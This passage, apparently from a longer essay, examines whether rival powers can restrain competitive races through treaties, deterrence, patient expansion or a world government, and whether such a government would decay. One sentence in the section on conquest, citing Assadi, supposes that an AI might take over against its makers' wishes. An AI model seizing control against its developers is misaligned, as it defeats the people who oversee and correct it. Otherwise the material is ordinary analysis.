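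MacAskill also hopes that the United States and China could both slow a very rapid acceleration of AI progress, since neither government would want to risk its position on the result. One could pledge to limit how many power stations it builds each year and the other could follow, with each checking that the other complied. With Ostrom's payoffs, a country that cheated would gain 1 unit in the first round and then lose 10 in every later round once the other side retaliated. But if cheating once puts a country permanently ahead, it has no later punishment to fear. MacAskill accepts that a country might hope to get ahead before its rival noticed, and that limits on software would be especially hard to enforce.

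Rivals in the AI industry have begun to ask for joint restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the leaders of several competing companies backed him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain.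 Competitors who ask for a common rule may want protection from newcomers, or they may be glad to hold back if everyone else has to. Their public support fits both explanations. An American law would not bind foreign developers, so the letter's request for an international effort matters.

Countries may be more willing to join an agreement if it is temporary. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. He says this helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Japan might have resented the naval ratio of 1922 less if the treaty had provided for an early review. But members can also prepare for the end of a temporary agreement. Japan planned ships to be completed just after the naval limits ended.

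### Being safe enough to ignore rivals

A group with a strong enough defence doesn't need anyone's agreement. Assadi's best historical example is the foragers of the Andaman Islands, who could do nothing to preserve their isolation once outsiders had better ships. Some islanders still live by foraging, but the people of North Sentinel Island now depend for protection on India, which bars visitors, as well as on the sea.

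Nuclear weapons can protect a weak country from much richer ones. Assadi puts North Korea's economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's, yet its bombs and its artillery near Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. These weapons also help it keep an economic system that might not otherwise survive. On Hear This Idea, he imagined an extreme case where every state had a bomb that could destroy the world. Any state could then refuse to build the digital minds its competitors were using, and threaten to detonate its bomb if anyone invaded.

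Lukas Finnveden objected that it is odd to call such a bomb defensive, and Assadi accepted that the term can mislead. Deterrence protects a group only while others believe the threat and nobody learns to block the weapons. A bomb could also go off by accident. If 20 states had world-destroying bombs, and each state had a 0.01% chance per year of setting one off this way, the chance of disaster would reach 50% within about 350 years.

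Strong defences also make agreements easier. In the table based on Fearon's example, when an attacker has only a 30% chance of success, both sides do better under almost any peaceful split than by attacking. Neither side then has to worry much that the other will strike first, so an imperfect treaty might be enough.

Distance in space could help defenders or attackers, and Assadi has no firm view on which side space favours. Defenders might see an attack from far away and have time to prepare, but an attacker could launch something small and extremely fast from any direction. A one-ton object moving at half the speed of light carries about as much energy as 60 of the largest nuclear bombs ever tested. The writer Gwern argues in *Colder Wars* that victims might not know who had attacked them, in which case they couldn't deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. In tens of billions of years,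 the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, though rivals inside each group could still compete.

A secure border does not stop competition for what lies outside it. Even if nobody ever used force, the groups most obsessed with expansion might be the first to claim most of the stars, as on the frontier Hanson describes. MacAskill suggests delaying the large-scale use of space until countries have agreed on how to share it. He notes that the stakes are enormous even within the solar system, because the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

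### Compete now, enjoy it later

Shulman offered a way out of this race in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, and Paul Christiano developed the idea in 2013. As Assadi explained it to Hear This Idea, a group that cares about happiness can claim as much territory as possible, save what it gains and turn to its real aims once safe from its rivals. Those aims would put it at very little disadvantage, because until then it would behave just like a group that wanted only to expand.

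Bostrom's eudaimonic agents fell behind because they grew by 2% a year while the fitness-maximisers grew by 3%. If they put off their music and parties and reinvested everything, they would grow by 3% too and keep their half of the wealth. Preserving their values might slow their growth slightly. If it lowered their annual growth rate by 0.01 percentage points, their share would fall from 50% to about 48% after 1,000 years and 27% after 10,000, which would still leave them an enormous amount to enjoy.

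Assadi cites a more sceptical treatment, Brian Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), which asks whether selection will favour altruism or work against it. One reason for doubt is that the patient group must keep its aims intact through a very long period in which acting on them is a disadvantage, and its members may come to like accumulating for its own sake. AI systems able to preserve goals unchanged would help, if the group trusted them. The group must also reach a time when it really is safe. If it relaxes too soon, it loses to those that kept expanding, but it may never relax if it is never sure of its safety.

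The strategy also requires large sacrifices from everyone who lives before that time, and Assadi doubts that we can count on people to give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future. Waiting may suit someone who wants there to be as much happiness as possible, because happiness in a billion years is worth as much to them as happiness now, but it doesn't work for someone who wants to pass on a living tradition. Foragers, for example, could not have saved their way of life by farming for ten thousand years and then going back to it.

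## Is a world government likely to form?

Treaties, strong defences and patience all leave rival powers in place, while a world government would end their military independence. Political units have grown from bands of relatives to states of more than a billion people. This trend makes a world government seem likely, but no state has ever ruled the whole world.

### What the past suggests

Assadi compares the growth of states to a similar pattern in the history of life. Single cells came first, then simple animals such as sponges, then animals with specialised parts, and then ant colonies and wolf packs. Humans went from bands to small farming towns, then to civilisations such as Rome and ancient China, and now have a global economy with one or a few superpowers. If the pattern continues, the next step is a world government. But many entities competed throughout that history, which gives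 reason to expect that competition will continue.

One problem with extending the trend is that the largest unit may grow even if nothing favours size. *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* (Stewart, 2019) discusses a version of this objection from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. Life began about as simple as it could be, so random change could make some of it more complex but could hardly make it simpler, and bacteria have stayed simple for billions of years. Human groups also started small, so the largest may have grown in the same way.

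Stewart replies that competition did favour larger groups, provided they could reward members who cooperated and punish those who didn't. Tribes that united could defeat tribes that hadn't. But he accepts that competition can't produce the final merger, because there will never be several world organisations on Earth to compete with each other. He thinks people would have to create a global organisation deliberately.

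The trend towards larger states has also reversed many times. According to *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, every hierarchical system of states and peoples shows a cycle of rise and fall. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. When one state becomes much stronger than its neighbours, they often ally against it, so the trend could stop at a handful of great powers.

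The fact that no state has ever ruled the world is weak evidence too, because for most of history a ruler's order would have taken at least several weeks to cross an ocean. If a world government became possible in 1945 and has had a 1% chance of forming each year since, there would still be a 44% chance that none had formed by 2026. At the same rate, there would be a 63% chance of one forming in the next hundred years.

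### Forming one by consent

World government was a popular idea after the Second World War. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Albert Einstein called in 1946 for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, and the United World Federalists, founded the next year, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation that could control armaments. Soviet leaders rejected all such proposals from the West as attempts to impose American capitalism. Fear of rivals gives states a reason to want a common government, but it also makes them reluctant to trust those rivals with it. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau saw a similar difficulty in 1756. He thought a European federation would benefit all the continent's rulers, but that they would never agree to one and only a revolution could create it.

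Assadi thinks the process might be gradual, with national elites handing over powers until international bodies could enforce their own decisions. It might also begin with a religion or ideology that doesn't exist yet. Someone asking in the year 600 whether a single state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought about the Byzantine and Persian empires and missed the rise of Islam. This is a good reason not to judge the prospects by existing institutions alone. The early caliphs united the region largely by conquest, though, so their success is weak evidence that states would unite by consent.

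Hanson suspects that elites are already merging, without any formal transfer of power. In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), he asked why countries regulate so many things alike. If nations compete, one country's refusal to use a technology should make others keener to use it. But many countries regulated nuclear power heavily, and nearly all copied the American way of allocating radio frequencies. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it didn't. Early in the Covid pandemic, health authorities around the world planned to treat the virus like earlier ones, then suddenly switched to lockdowns and masks.

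Hanson's explanation is that elites everywhere talk to one another until they agree, and regulators then follow the consensus because they would take more blame for a failure if they had acted alone. He compares this to a forager band that gossips about a problem, settles on an answer and looks down on anyone who ignores it. Small communities such as towns and firms usually end up with one stable ruling group, and Hanson thinks the world may be developing one too. Over time, that group might become a kind of world government.

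Some of this convergence may have other causes. Hanson says that major powers may have pressured countries that wanted nuclear power, because of its link to nuclear weapons. He also credits John Nye with the point that only a few countries can use a new technology at first, so they write the rules and latecomers copy them. Countries have since differed more than his essay suggests. He wrote that authorities everywhere had rejected Covid trials that deliberately infected volunteers, but Britain approved one in early 2021. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while China was building more than any other country.

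A harder test is whether elites hold back when their own country would gain by going ahead. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler (2025) note that countries hoarded protective equipment and tests during the pandemic, and that some spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. Governments competed for supplies in the same few months that they copied one another's lockdowns. Fear of blame can stop a health minister from approving an unusual trial, but it probably has less influence on a general who expects to win a war.

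Shared opinion still matters. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson complains that elites who think like foragers have brought about enough regulation to severely limit evolutionary pressure. If he is right, these elites already provide a partial safeguard, though it would last only while they agreed.

World trade rose from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, and formal institutions such as the International Criminal Court have multiplied. Jebari and Adler take these trends as a sign that integration may be only a few centuries from completion. But most of the rise in trade came before the 2008 financial crisis, and the institutions still depend on states that can ignore them. The United States, China and Russia are not members of the court. Mongolia is a member, but it let Vladimir Putin visit in 2024 without arresting him, even though the court had issued a warrant for his arrest.

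The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. In January 2025 the US government announced that it would leave the World Health Organization. A revival is still possible, since the United Nations was founded after the League of Nations failed. But the recent record gives little reason to think that international bodies are on their way to being able to coerce powerful states.

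### Forming one by conquest

Sufficiently uneven economic growth could give one country the means to conquer the others. As a precedent, Assadi cites the industrial revolution, which he says raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. He suggests a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from around 15%, roughly where he puts China and the United States, to perhaps 95%.

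That last step is much larger than the British one. To go from 1% to 15%, a country's output must grow by a factor about 17 times as large as everyone else's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%, and reaching 95% would take a factor about 108 times as large as everyone else's. Assadi gives no source for the British figures, which may also overstate Britain's rise. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Britain's share, without its colonies, at roughly 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870. Relative growth on that scale would take a country from 15% to only about 36%.

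The next table shows how long a country that starts with 15% of world output would need, depending on how fast its economy grows relative to the rest of the world's.

| Share of world output reached | Relative growth of 2% a year | Relative growth of 10% a year | Relative growth of 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88 years | 18 years | 4 years |
| 75% | 143 years | 30 years | 7 years |
| 95% | 236 years | 49 years | 12 years |

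The 2% column also covers another of Assadi's scenarios, in which one country keeps growing at a normal modern rate while its rivals stagnate. The rivals would have many decades to copy it or unite against it. Germany and the United States industrialised in less time than that, and Britain lost its lead.

AI might make possible a lead of 50% a year, which sounds absurd by historical standards. At present machines need workers, so a country can't double its output just by doubling its machines. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, that limit would disappear, and in some conventional economic models growth could then speed up enormously. AI that could improve its own design might speed it up further. The first country to reach this stage might gain an overwhelming advantage. But several might reach it at nearly the same time, and Assadi notes that the AI itself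 might take over against its makers' wishes.

Even an overwhelming economic advantage might not be enough to conquer a country with nuclear weapons. Wealth used to matter so much for conquest because a rich country can usually buy a bigger army than a poor one. But a nuclear-armed defender can deter a bigger army if it can do more damage to the attacker than victory is worth.

Say one country has 95% of world output and wants to conquer a holdout that has the other 5%. The most it can gain is that 5%. If the holdout could destroy a tenth of the attacker's economy, or 9.5% of world output, an attack would lose money on average whenever the chance of retaliation was above 53%. If the attacker had 99% of world output, a retaliation risk of just over 10% would be enough to make attacking unprofitable. So as the attacker gets richer, it has more to lose and less to win. (The sum leaves out the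 dead, who would presumably matter to it as well.)

A threat to retaliate is less believable if carrying it out would be suicide. The stronger side could also avoid giving the holdout a clear occasion to retaliate, for instance by cutting off trade and offering generous terms for joining. Assadi expects that a world government would come about through some mixture of consent and force, such as this one.

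New technology could also restore the connection between wealth and conquest. If a single nuclear power learned to block missiles reliably, it could threaten everyone else without fearing retaliation. If every country could do this, one with superior conventional forces might be able to conquer the rest. Assadi adds that the more technology favours defence, the faster one country would have to pull ahead of the others to overwhelm them. Rivals might also attack before an opponent finished a missile shield, like the weakening side in Fearon's example, which fights now because it expects to be helpless next year.

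The political scientist John Mearsheimer doubts that any state could dominate the globe, because oceans make it hard to project military power. Jebari and Adler reply that the British Empire, which they think came closest to global dominance, lacked satellites, long-range drones and nuclear-powered ships. They are probably right that oceans matter less now. But reaching a distant country is easier than controlling it, and better transport offers no defence against its missiles.

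### Why some theorists expect one anyway

Alexander Wendt, another political scientist, argued in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) that a global monopoly on legitimate organised violence will eventually form, and guessed that it would take 100 to 200 years. He thinks the pressures behind a world state are strong enough to produce one largely regardless of the route people take.

Wendt's argument starts from a desire for recognition. People and groups want others to treat them as equals with rights of their own, and they sometimes risk their safety to get this. He argues that unequal relationships are unstable because the weaker side resists and the stronger side gets little satisfaction from the respect of people it looks down on. Meanwhile, rivalry between states leads them to develop more destructive weapons, so refusing recognition becomes more dangerous. Great powers have the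 most to lose from equality, but Wendt expects them to find equality harder to refuse as smaller states and terrorist groups gain the means to hurt them.

He expects the world to pass through five stages. Rival states first form a simple system, then a society whose members accept one another's right to exist, which limits what they fight over. The third stage is a world society whose members expect to settle disputes peacefully, and the fourth is a system of collective security in which members defend one another against aggressors. Any state could still withdraw from that system, so mutual recognition would be secure only in the fifth stage, when a world state could enforce it.

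Wendt describes this as a process with a natural end and compares it to the growth of an embryo. A puppy doesn't try to become a dog, but it will become one unless disease or death intervenes. Biologists are confident of this because they have watched many puppies grow up, but no one has observed how states develop on any other planet. The weapons that push states towards union could also destroy them first, as disease or death can stop a puppy from growing up.

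Other critics object to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, points out that Wendt belongs to the constructivist school, which holds that people make and remake international politics through their ideas. Shannon adds that very little in human life is certain apart from death. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* raises the related problem that if early events limit what can happen later, political history need not lead to a single outcome.

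The desire for recognition can also break states apart. Many of the countries that have joined the United Nations since 1945 exist because their people wanted recognition as separate nations, and a world state might face the same demand from hundreds of groups at once. Wendt allows for setbacks, but if any amount of fragmentation counts as a setback, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against his view. Nuclear weapons aren't clear evidence for it either, because they make a world of separate states more dangerous but also let some states feel safe without a common government.

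Jebari and Adler make a more modest claim. They argue that some form of world system of governance is likely, and that it would make human extinction less likely. They draw on all three of the main schools in international relations:

- Some realists, who emphasise power and security, have thought that nuclear weapons would force states to accept a common authority. James Burnham argued in 1947 that the alternative was the destruction of civilisation.
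- Constructivists emphasise ideas and identities, and here the paper relies on Wendt.
- Liberals emphasise trade, institutions and democracy, which they expect to reinforce one another until war becomes almost unthinkable, as it has between France and Germany.

The three schools are partly rival accounts of how the world works, so their predictions shouldn't be treated as independent chances of the same result. Suppose each school, if right, would give a 60% chance of a world system. Treating these as independent chances would put the overall chance at 94%, but someone who thinks exactly one school is right should put it at 60%. The right figure is probably in between, because trade and fear of nuclear war can both push states together. The paper also relies on the members of each school who expect unity. Mearsheimer is a realist too, but he thinks international institutions mostly serve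 the interests of powerful states.

*On the emergence of history's reins*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by two writers posting as Owen and Raymond, instead discusses what it would take for anyone to steer history deliberately. A powerful enough actor or coalition would have to foresee how new forces arise, care about the distant future, and coordinate well enough to act. Nobody is close to meeting these conditions today. But the writers expect AI to improve foresight and to help people negotiate, through assistants that could examine both sides' secrets and then be deleted. AI could also concentrate power, since rulers would no longer need workers' cooperation or deputies they couldn't fully trust.

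They think it very likely that someone will eventually steer the long-term future, and that this control would probably be permanent because whoever held it could stop any rival from emerging. They admit that AI could also make competition so intense that nobody can steer. Even if they are right that someone will, it need not be a world government, since a coalition of independent powers or a well-informed democracy could also do it.

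These arguments are more convincing about the very long run than about the next few centuries. If a world government has a 0.1% chance of forming each year, one is almost certain to form within ten thousand years, but the chance within two centuries is only 18%. The yearly chance might also change. Jebari and Adler report that Daniel Deudney, a realist who favours joint controls on nuclear weapons, expects such a system to be stable at least while Earth is the only geopolitical actor. If independent settlements spread through space after 300 years and made unification impossible, the total chance would never exceed about 26%.

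The evidence here doesn't justify a precise forecast. A world government by consent looks unlikely this century unless some catastrophe changes what states will accept. Whether one forms by conquest depends mostly on whether AI gives one country a sudden lead and a way to block its rivals' missiles, and nobody can rule that out.

### What would count as a world government?

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) notes that some scholars who take the idea seriously have a formal world state in mind, while others want something much looser. Jebari and Adler deliberately include both. They would count a worldwide union like the European Union, because war between its members would be nearly impossible. But an evolutionary future doesn't require war, since countries at peace could still undercut one another by using tireless digital workers. Freer trade might increase the pressure to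 do so.

The proposals therefore differ in whether they could stop a country from adopting a profitable practice that the others reject.

| Arrangement | Who controls armed force | Could it stop the practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's global elite | Individual states | Only while leaders mind disapproval more than they want the profit |
| A worldwide union like the EU | Individual states | Often, but a member could leave |
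| Deudney's joint controls | Individual states, with shared control over nuclear weapons | Only if the practice involved those weapons |
| Wendt's world state | States may keep armies, but a common authority makes binding decisions about force | Only if its authority extended beyond security |
| Assadi's world government | The world government and those it permits | Yes, if its leaders chose to |

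Wendt's world state would not need a single leader, and it could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members. It would have the monopoly on legitimate force that Weber's definition of a state requires, but it might still allow unrestricted economic competition.

A loose federation could have the same weakness for a different reason. Under the Articles of Confederation, the American Congress could declare war but not levy taxes, so it had to ask the states for money and often didn't get it. A world federation on those terms might ban a practice and then be unable to pay anyone to enforce the ban. For this debate, a world government has to be able to compel a member that would gain by disobeying, and to stop it from leaving.

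An EU-like union that fell short of a world government might still amount to strong multilateral coordination, if its members valued it enough to obey it. Someone could therefore put the chance of a world system of governance at 60% and the chance of a world government at 20%. They would then have to decide how many of the looser systems could restrain competition.

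## Would a world government decay or govern badly?

A world government that could compel every member to obey and prevent any from leaving might still use its power badly. Critics make two distinct complaints. One is that it would govern badly from the start, because it would be enormous and have no competitors. The other is that it would get worse with age, which Hanson calls rot. A state could waste a fifth of its budget for a thousand years without getting worse, or run well for a century and then become too rigid to change.

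### Too large and too closely managed

Hanson thinks the people who run organisations tend to make them too large and manage them too closely from the top. He calls this the empire bias. His evidence, in the Overcoming Bias post *The Empire Bias*, comes from firms. The largest firms are less profitable and too often reinvest money they could pay out to shareholders, and mergers tend to lose money. He suspects that managers like size and control because both bring status.

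In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, Hanson compares a dozen separate companies with the same companies run as divisions of one large firm. Each division could keep its own accounts and pay its manager by results, and the chief executive could intervene only in the rare cases where coordinating the divisions would help. In theory, the large firm should do at least as well as the dozen small ones, yet Hanson reads the profit figures as showing that the largest firms would do better if they split up. His best explanation is that the hands-off arrangement would work but few chief executives will choose it, because someone with so little to do would find it hard to justify earning more than the division managers.

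According to Hanson, the bias is worse in governments. A firm that keeps losing money soon runs out, whereas a state can be inefficient for a long time before war or revolt threatens it. Rulers prevent war and revolt more by securing loyalty than by providing good services, and a larger empire helps them secure loyalty. Voters tend not to notice the drawbacks of size. A world government would face even fewer threats, so he expects its agencies to be even larger and more intrusive.

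This is mainly an argument about waste, and some waste may be worth tolerating. If unwanted competition would eventually deprive people of most of what they value, a government that made them a fifth poorer would be worth having, provided it stopped the competition. Hanson accepts this in principle. He says that whether a world government would be worth its drawbacks depends on how serious and frequent global coordination problems are, and on how much better people get at structuring large organisations.

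### No one to copy and no one to fear

Hanson argues that the Soviet Union collapsed because its citizens could eventually see how much more productive the West was. Citizens of a worldwide Soviet Union would have had no such comparison. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues more broadly that competition between countries for investment and skilled workers discourages governments from taxing too heavily and rewards those that find better policies. His examples include Britain in the nineteenth century and, more recently, the fast-growing "Asian Tigers". A world government would have no other states to learn from.

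Some of the competition Somin values is the kind that worries Assadi, because the same rivalry can push governments towards better policies or trap them in bad ones. Somin opposes a plan, endorsed by about 140 governments, for a 15% minimum tax on multinational firms, because it would stop countries from using lower taxes to attract them. A supporter of the plan could reply that each country lowers its taxes only because the others do, and that they all end up with less revenue than they want.

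Outside threats also help hold a country together. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicted that a world government would inspire less loyalty than nations do and would underestimate how serious local complaints were. In the discussion of *A Brief Chat on World Government*, one commenter argued that internal politics keeps the American government stable, so it would hardly change if no other country could compete with it. One of the chat's two participants replied that the individual states would then have less reason to stay in the union and more reason to grab what they could. Both views have some historical support. Courts, elections and a free press expose corruption without foreign help, but the American states gave up the Articles of Confederation partly because they feared foreign powers.

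The other person in the chat expected an organisation without rivals to deteriorate until it was only just competent enough to avoid destroying itself. It could then survive one crisis but not two at once. If a severe epidemic and a financial collapse each had an independent 5% chance of happening in any year, both would happen in the same year about once every 400 years. A government that weak could still last for many generations, though it might not enforce much.

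### Tangled rules and divided citizens

A government can become harder to change even if nobody wants it to grow. Lawmakers add exceptions and agencies to deal with particular problems, and each addition may depend on several older rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict, while a hundred rules form 4,950. The more pairs people have to check before changing anything, the less they will change. This problem should grow as a government ages, unlike the empire bias, which could be as bad in the first year as in the five-hundredth.

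Hanson (2026), in *Why Excess Regulation?*, adds that slow-changing governments now control fast-changing systems such as markets, which makes society as a whole worse at adapting. He thinks war partly caused this, because it rewarded empires that could tax and draft people without letting them interfere. But a slow regulator may be an advantage for Assadi's purposes, because he wants to prevent some of that adaptation.

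A world government would also rule people who want very different things. Suppose half the world wants a tax rate of 20% and the other half wants 40%. A single rate of 30% leaves everyone 10 points from what they wanted, but two governments could satisfy everybody. Somin thinks almost any major global policy would severely harm some group. These differences are a good argument against global rules on matters regions could decide separately. The argument is much weaker when one region's choice affects everyone else, such as when a single country builds the tireless digital workers the rest have banned.

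Discontent can build up for a long time and then end a state suddenly. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions that choose between accepting the existing order and rebelling at some loss to themselves. A little dissatisfaction usually did no harm, but it could trigger a sudden collapse once enough political inequality had built up. States in the model were least stable when their leaders were at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test the model, so they checked how much the results depended on their assumptions. If they are right, a world government might look strongest shortly before it fell.

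### Uninformed voters with nowhere to go

Elections might correct some of these faults, but Somin doubts that voters would know enough. One vote almost never decides a national election, so most people have little reason to study policy. Many Americans cannot name the three branches of their government. He expects the problem to be worse in a world democracy, because Americans would have to understand the problems of Africa and China, and vice versa.

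The size of a world electorate would probably add little to the problem of voter ignorance. One vote among four billion is even less likely to decide an election than one among 100 million, but the chance was already too small to justify hours of study. The range of subjects voters would have to judge is a bigger problem. Parents can judge a local school partly from experience, but few of them know anything about irrigation on another continent.

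People can also escape a bad government by leaving, which Somin calls voting with their feet. Since they decide where to live, they have good reason to find out about a place before moving there. Nobody could emigrate from a world government. Somin, who favours nearly open borders, admits that a world government might make it easier to move between regions. That would help people escape bad regional policies, but not bad global ones. How much people would lose depends partly on how free they are to leave now, and many who want to emigrate can't find a country that will admit them.

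Somin also warns that a democratic world government could turn into a dictatorship. He calculates that a 1% risk each year would add up to 37% over a century. The correct figure is 63%, because 37% is the chance that the government would stay democratic throughout. The correction strengthens his point, although the 1% is only an illustration.

### Do old institutions rot?

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson doesn't claim to know the answer. He divides systems into those that keep improving and those that decline, then asks which kind a world government would resemble. Life as a whole keeps improving, and so do industries with many varied firms. Individual organisms, large software systems, legal codes, firms and empires seem to grow for a while and then decline. As an argument, his worry looks like this:

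1. A system can keep improving if it contains many separate units and better ones can replace worse ones.
2. A single unit tends to become rigid with age, because each change ties its parts more closely together and makes the next change more expensive.
3. A world government would be a single unit with nothing ready to replace it.

Other systems decline, so by analogy a world government would probably become rigid, and could make the rest of the world more rigid too. This argument works only if the causes of their decline would also be present in a world government.

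Software is the best support for the second premise. Programmers add features haphazardly until parts that used to be separate depend on one another. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but Hanson says programmers almost always discard a large system eventually and write a new one from scratch. The trouble comes from inside the system, so having no rivals would not prevent it. But programmers can build the new system while the old one is still running. A world government would have to replace its own parts while using them, because two governments can't both hold a monopoly on legitimate force.

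Legal codes become tangled in much the same way, and people have sometimes simplified them. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian had scholars reorganise and simplify Roman law. Napoleon later adapted the result, and European conquests spread it around the world. Justinian's reform required only a determined ruler, but the later adaptation and spread owed a lot to competition between states.

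The comparison with living bodies is the weakest argument that a world government would decay. Animals age partly because natural selection favours genes that help them reproduce when young, even if the same genes harm them later. Governments do not reproduce, so this explanation gives no reason to expect them to age.

Hanson cites Peneder and Woerter (2014) and Delbono and Lambertini (2020) for the claim that industries with very few firms innovate less. Both papers concern an "inverted U", a pattern in which innovation is highest when competition is moderate. A firm without rivals has little need to improve, but if it has many, they may copy its improvements before it can profit from them. The pattern supports Hanson's doubts about monopoly, but it also suggests that innovation falls when competition is very intense. Applying it to a world government requires further argument, because a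 government doesn't sell its services to customers who can refuse to buy them.

Evidence from firms gives his argument little support. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied 26,561 North American companies that traded on the stock market between 1950 and 2009. Their chance of disappearing hardly depended on age, and a typical group lost half its members in about ten years. Disappearing also didn't usually mean failure. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of cases, and bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for 8%.

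If companies' risk of dying stayed the same forever, probably not even one in 100 million would survive 200 years. But some firms have lasted far longer, such as Kongo Gumi, a Japanese builder founded in 578 that went into liquidation in 2006. A few organisations therefore seem to be much sturdier than the rest. Hanson accepts that firms' death rates don't depend on age, but he points to evidence that older firms grow more slowly. Slower growth isn't necessarily decay, because a firm that already sells to most of its possible customers can't keep doubling.

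### How long states have lasted

Old states are the closest comparison, and they do show signs of ageing. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used survival analysis, which measures how the risk of death changes with age. The sample contained 324 premodern states from five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk that a state would end rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database of 291 societies showed the same pattern. An earlier study of only 42 empires had found no effect of age.

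An "end" in these data is often only a change of ruling elite or a loss of independence. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies catastrophic risks, warns that the dataset does not separate these from disastrous collapses. Many of the dates are also uncertain. States that lasted only a few years may have left no record, which would make young states look safer than they were. *Cliophysics*, a study of African political systems, found different patterns in different countries. In some, the risk was high at first, then steady, and rose again later.

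It matters whether the risk keeps rising or levels off. The next table compares three imaginary governments, each with a 45% chance of lasting 200 years. The first has a constant 0.4% risk of ending each year. The second's risk climbs from 0.1% to 0.7% over 200 years and then stays there. The third's risk climbs at the same pace but never levels off.

| Chance of lasting | Constant risk | Risk rises, then levels off | Risk keeps rising |
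|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 67% | 78% | 78% |
| 200 years | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 400 years | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| 1,000 years | 2% | 0.2% | Almost zero |

Ageing makes a large difference after the first few centuries, but even the government that never ages will probably be gone within a thousand years. To last much longer, a world government would have to avoid ageing and also have a far lower risk of collapse than this one.

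A world government might well be safer than premodern states were, because it would have no neighbours. But *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, which describes a computer model of states in the Old World, suggests that this might help less than expected. In the model, neighbours annexed about 70% of states, but the largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, and all fell to internal crises. These crises came when the population outgrew the opportunities open to its elite. The model assumes this mechanism, so it can't show that the mechanism is real. Economic growth might also give a modern elite more opportunities, at least while it lasted.

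Scheffer and colleagues suggest several other reasons why states might weaken with age, including environmental damage and growing complexity and inequality, all of which could happen without a foreign enemy. These are good reasons to expect a world government to become more fragile over its first few centuries, but nobody can say how quickly, because no one has observed a state with no rivals.

### Guiding cultural evolution

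In his later writing, Hanson worries that whole cultures, as well as governments, can decline. He calls a culture adaptive if it helps its members survive and multiply. *A Governance Innovation Crisis* describes two ways of keeping a culture adaptive. One, which he calls "dumb" evolution, requires no understanding. Different cultures try different customs, and those with harmful customs shrink or disappear. This works only if there are enough different cultures, if harmful customs cause real losses, and if neither the cultures nor their surroundings change too fast. Hanson thinks the modern world falls far short of these conditions. A world government that imposed the same customs everywhere would leave even less variety.

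In managed evolution, a society uses reason to steer itself. It could aim directly at staying adaptive, or adopt an inspiring goal that would have the same effect, such as having a million people live in space. About half the people who answered Hanson's poll chose an inspiring goal as the most promising option, and the eight AI language models he asked gave the same answer, though that is little evidence that it would work. In *The End of Culture*, he suggests markets that would estimate how well particular small groups will do in the long run. Pursuing either goal requires a government that can do so competently for a very long time, and Hanson says no existing form of government has proved that it can.

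Hanson's candidate is futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he says that if it worked as well as he hopes, organisations could grow much larger without becoming inefficient, and a world government might even form. But he suspects that past governments were so weak that they had to leave much of life to competition, which kept cultures adaptive. More capable governments with the wrong goals could lead their societies into decline faster. Hanson expects this to work out in the long run, after a possibly painful transition, because societies with better goals would do so much better than others. This requires more than one society, so it couldn't happen under a single world government.

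Hanson opens *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2025) by saying that futurists have dreamed all his life of humanity coming together to decide its fate consciously. Soon afterwards, he wrote on Overcoming Bias that most possible solutions to cultural drift (cultural change that selection no longer corrects) offer humanity little of this conscious control. Assadi thinks the main attraction of a world government is that people could use it to choose their future. If Hanson is right, they might choose a culture that couldn't sustain itself. A government that allowed only sustainable cultures would last longer but leave people with fewer choices.

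### Designs that might last

One reply is to give a world government less to do. A reader of *Will World Government Rot?* proposed a central body that would deal with threats to the whole planet, guarantee human rights and leave almost everything else to others. Hanson asked whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough. With fewer tasks, a government would have fewer rules to untangle, voters would have less to learn, and a diverse population would have less to fight about.

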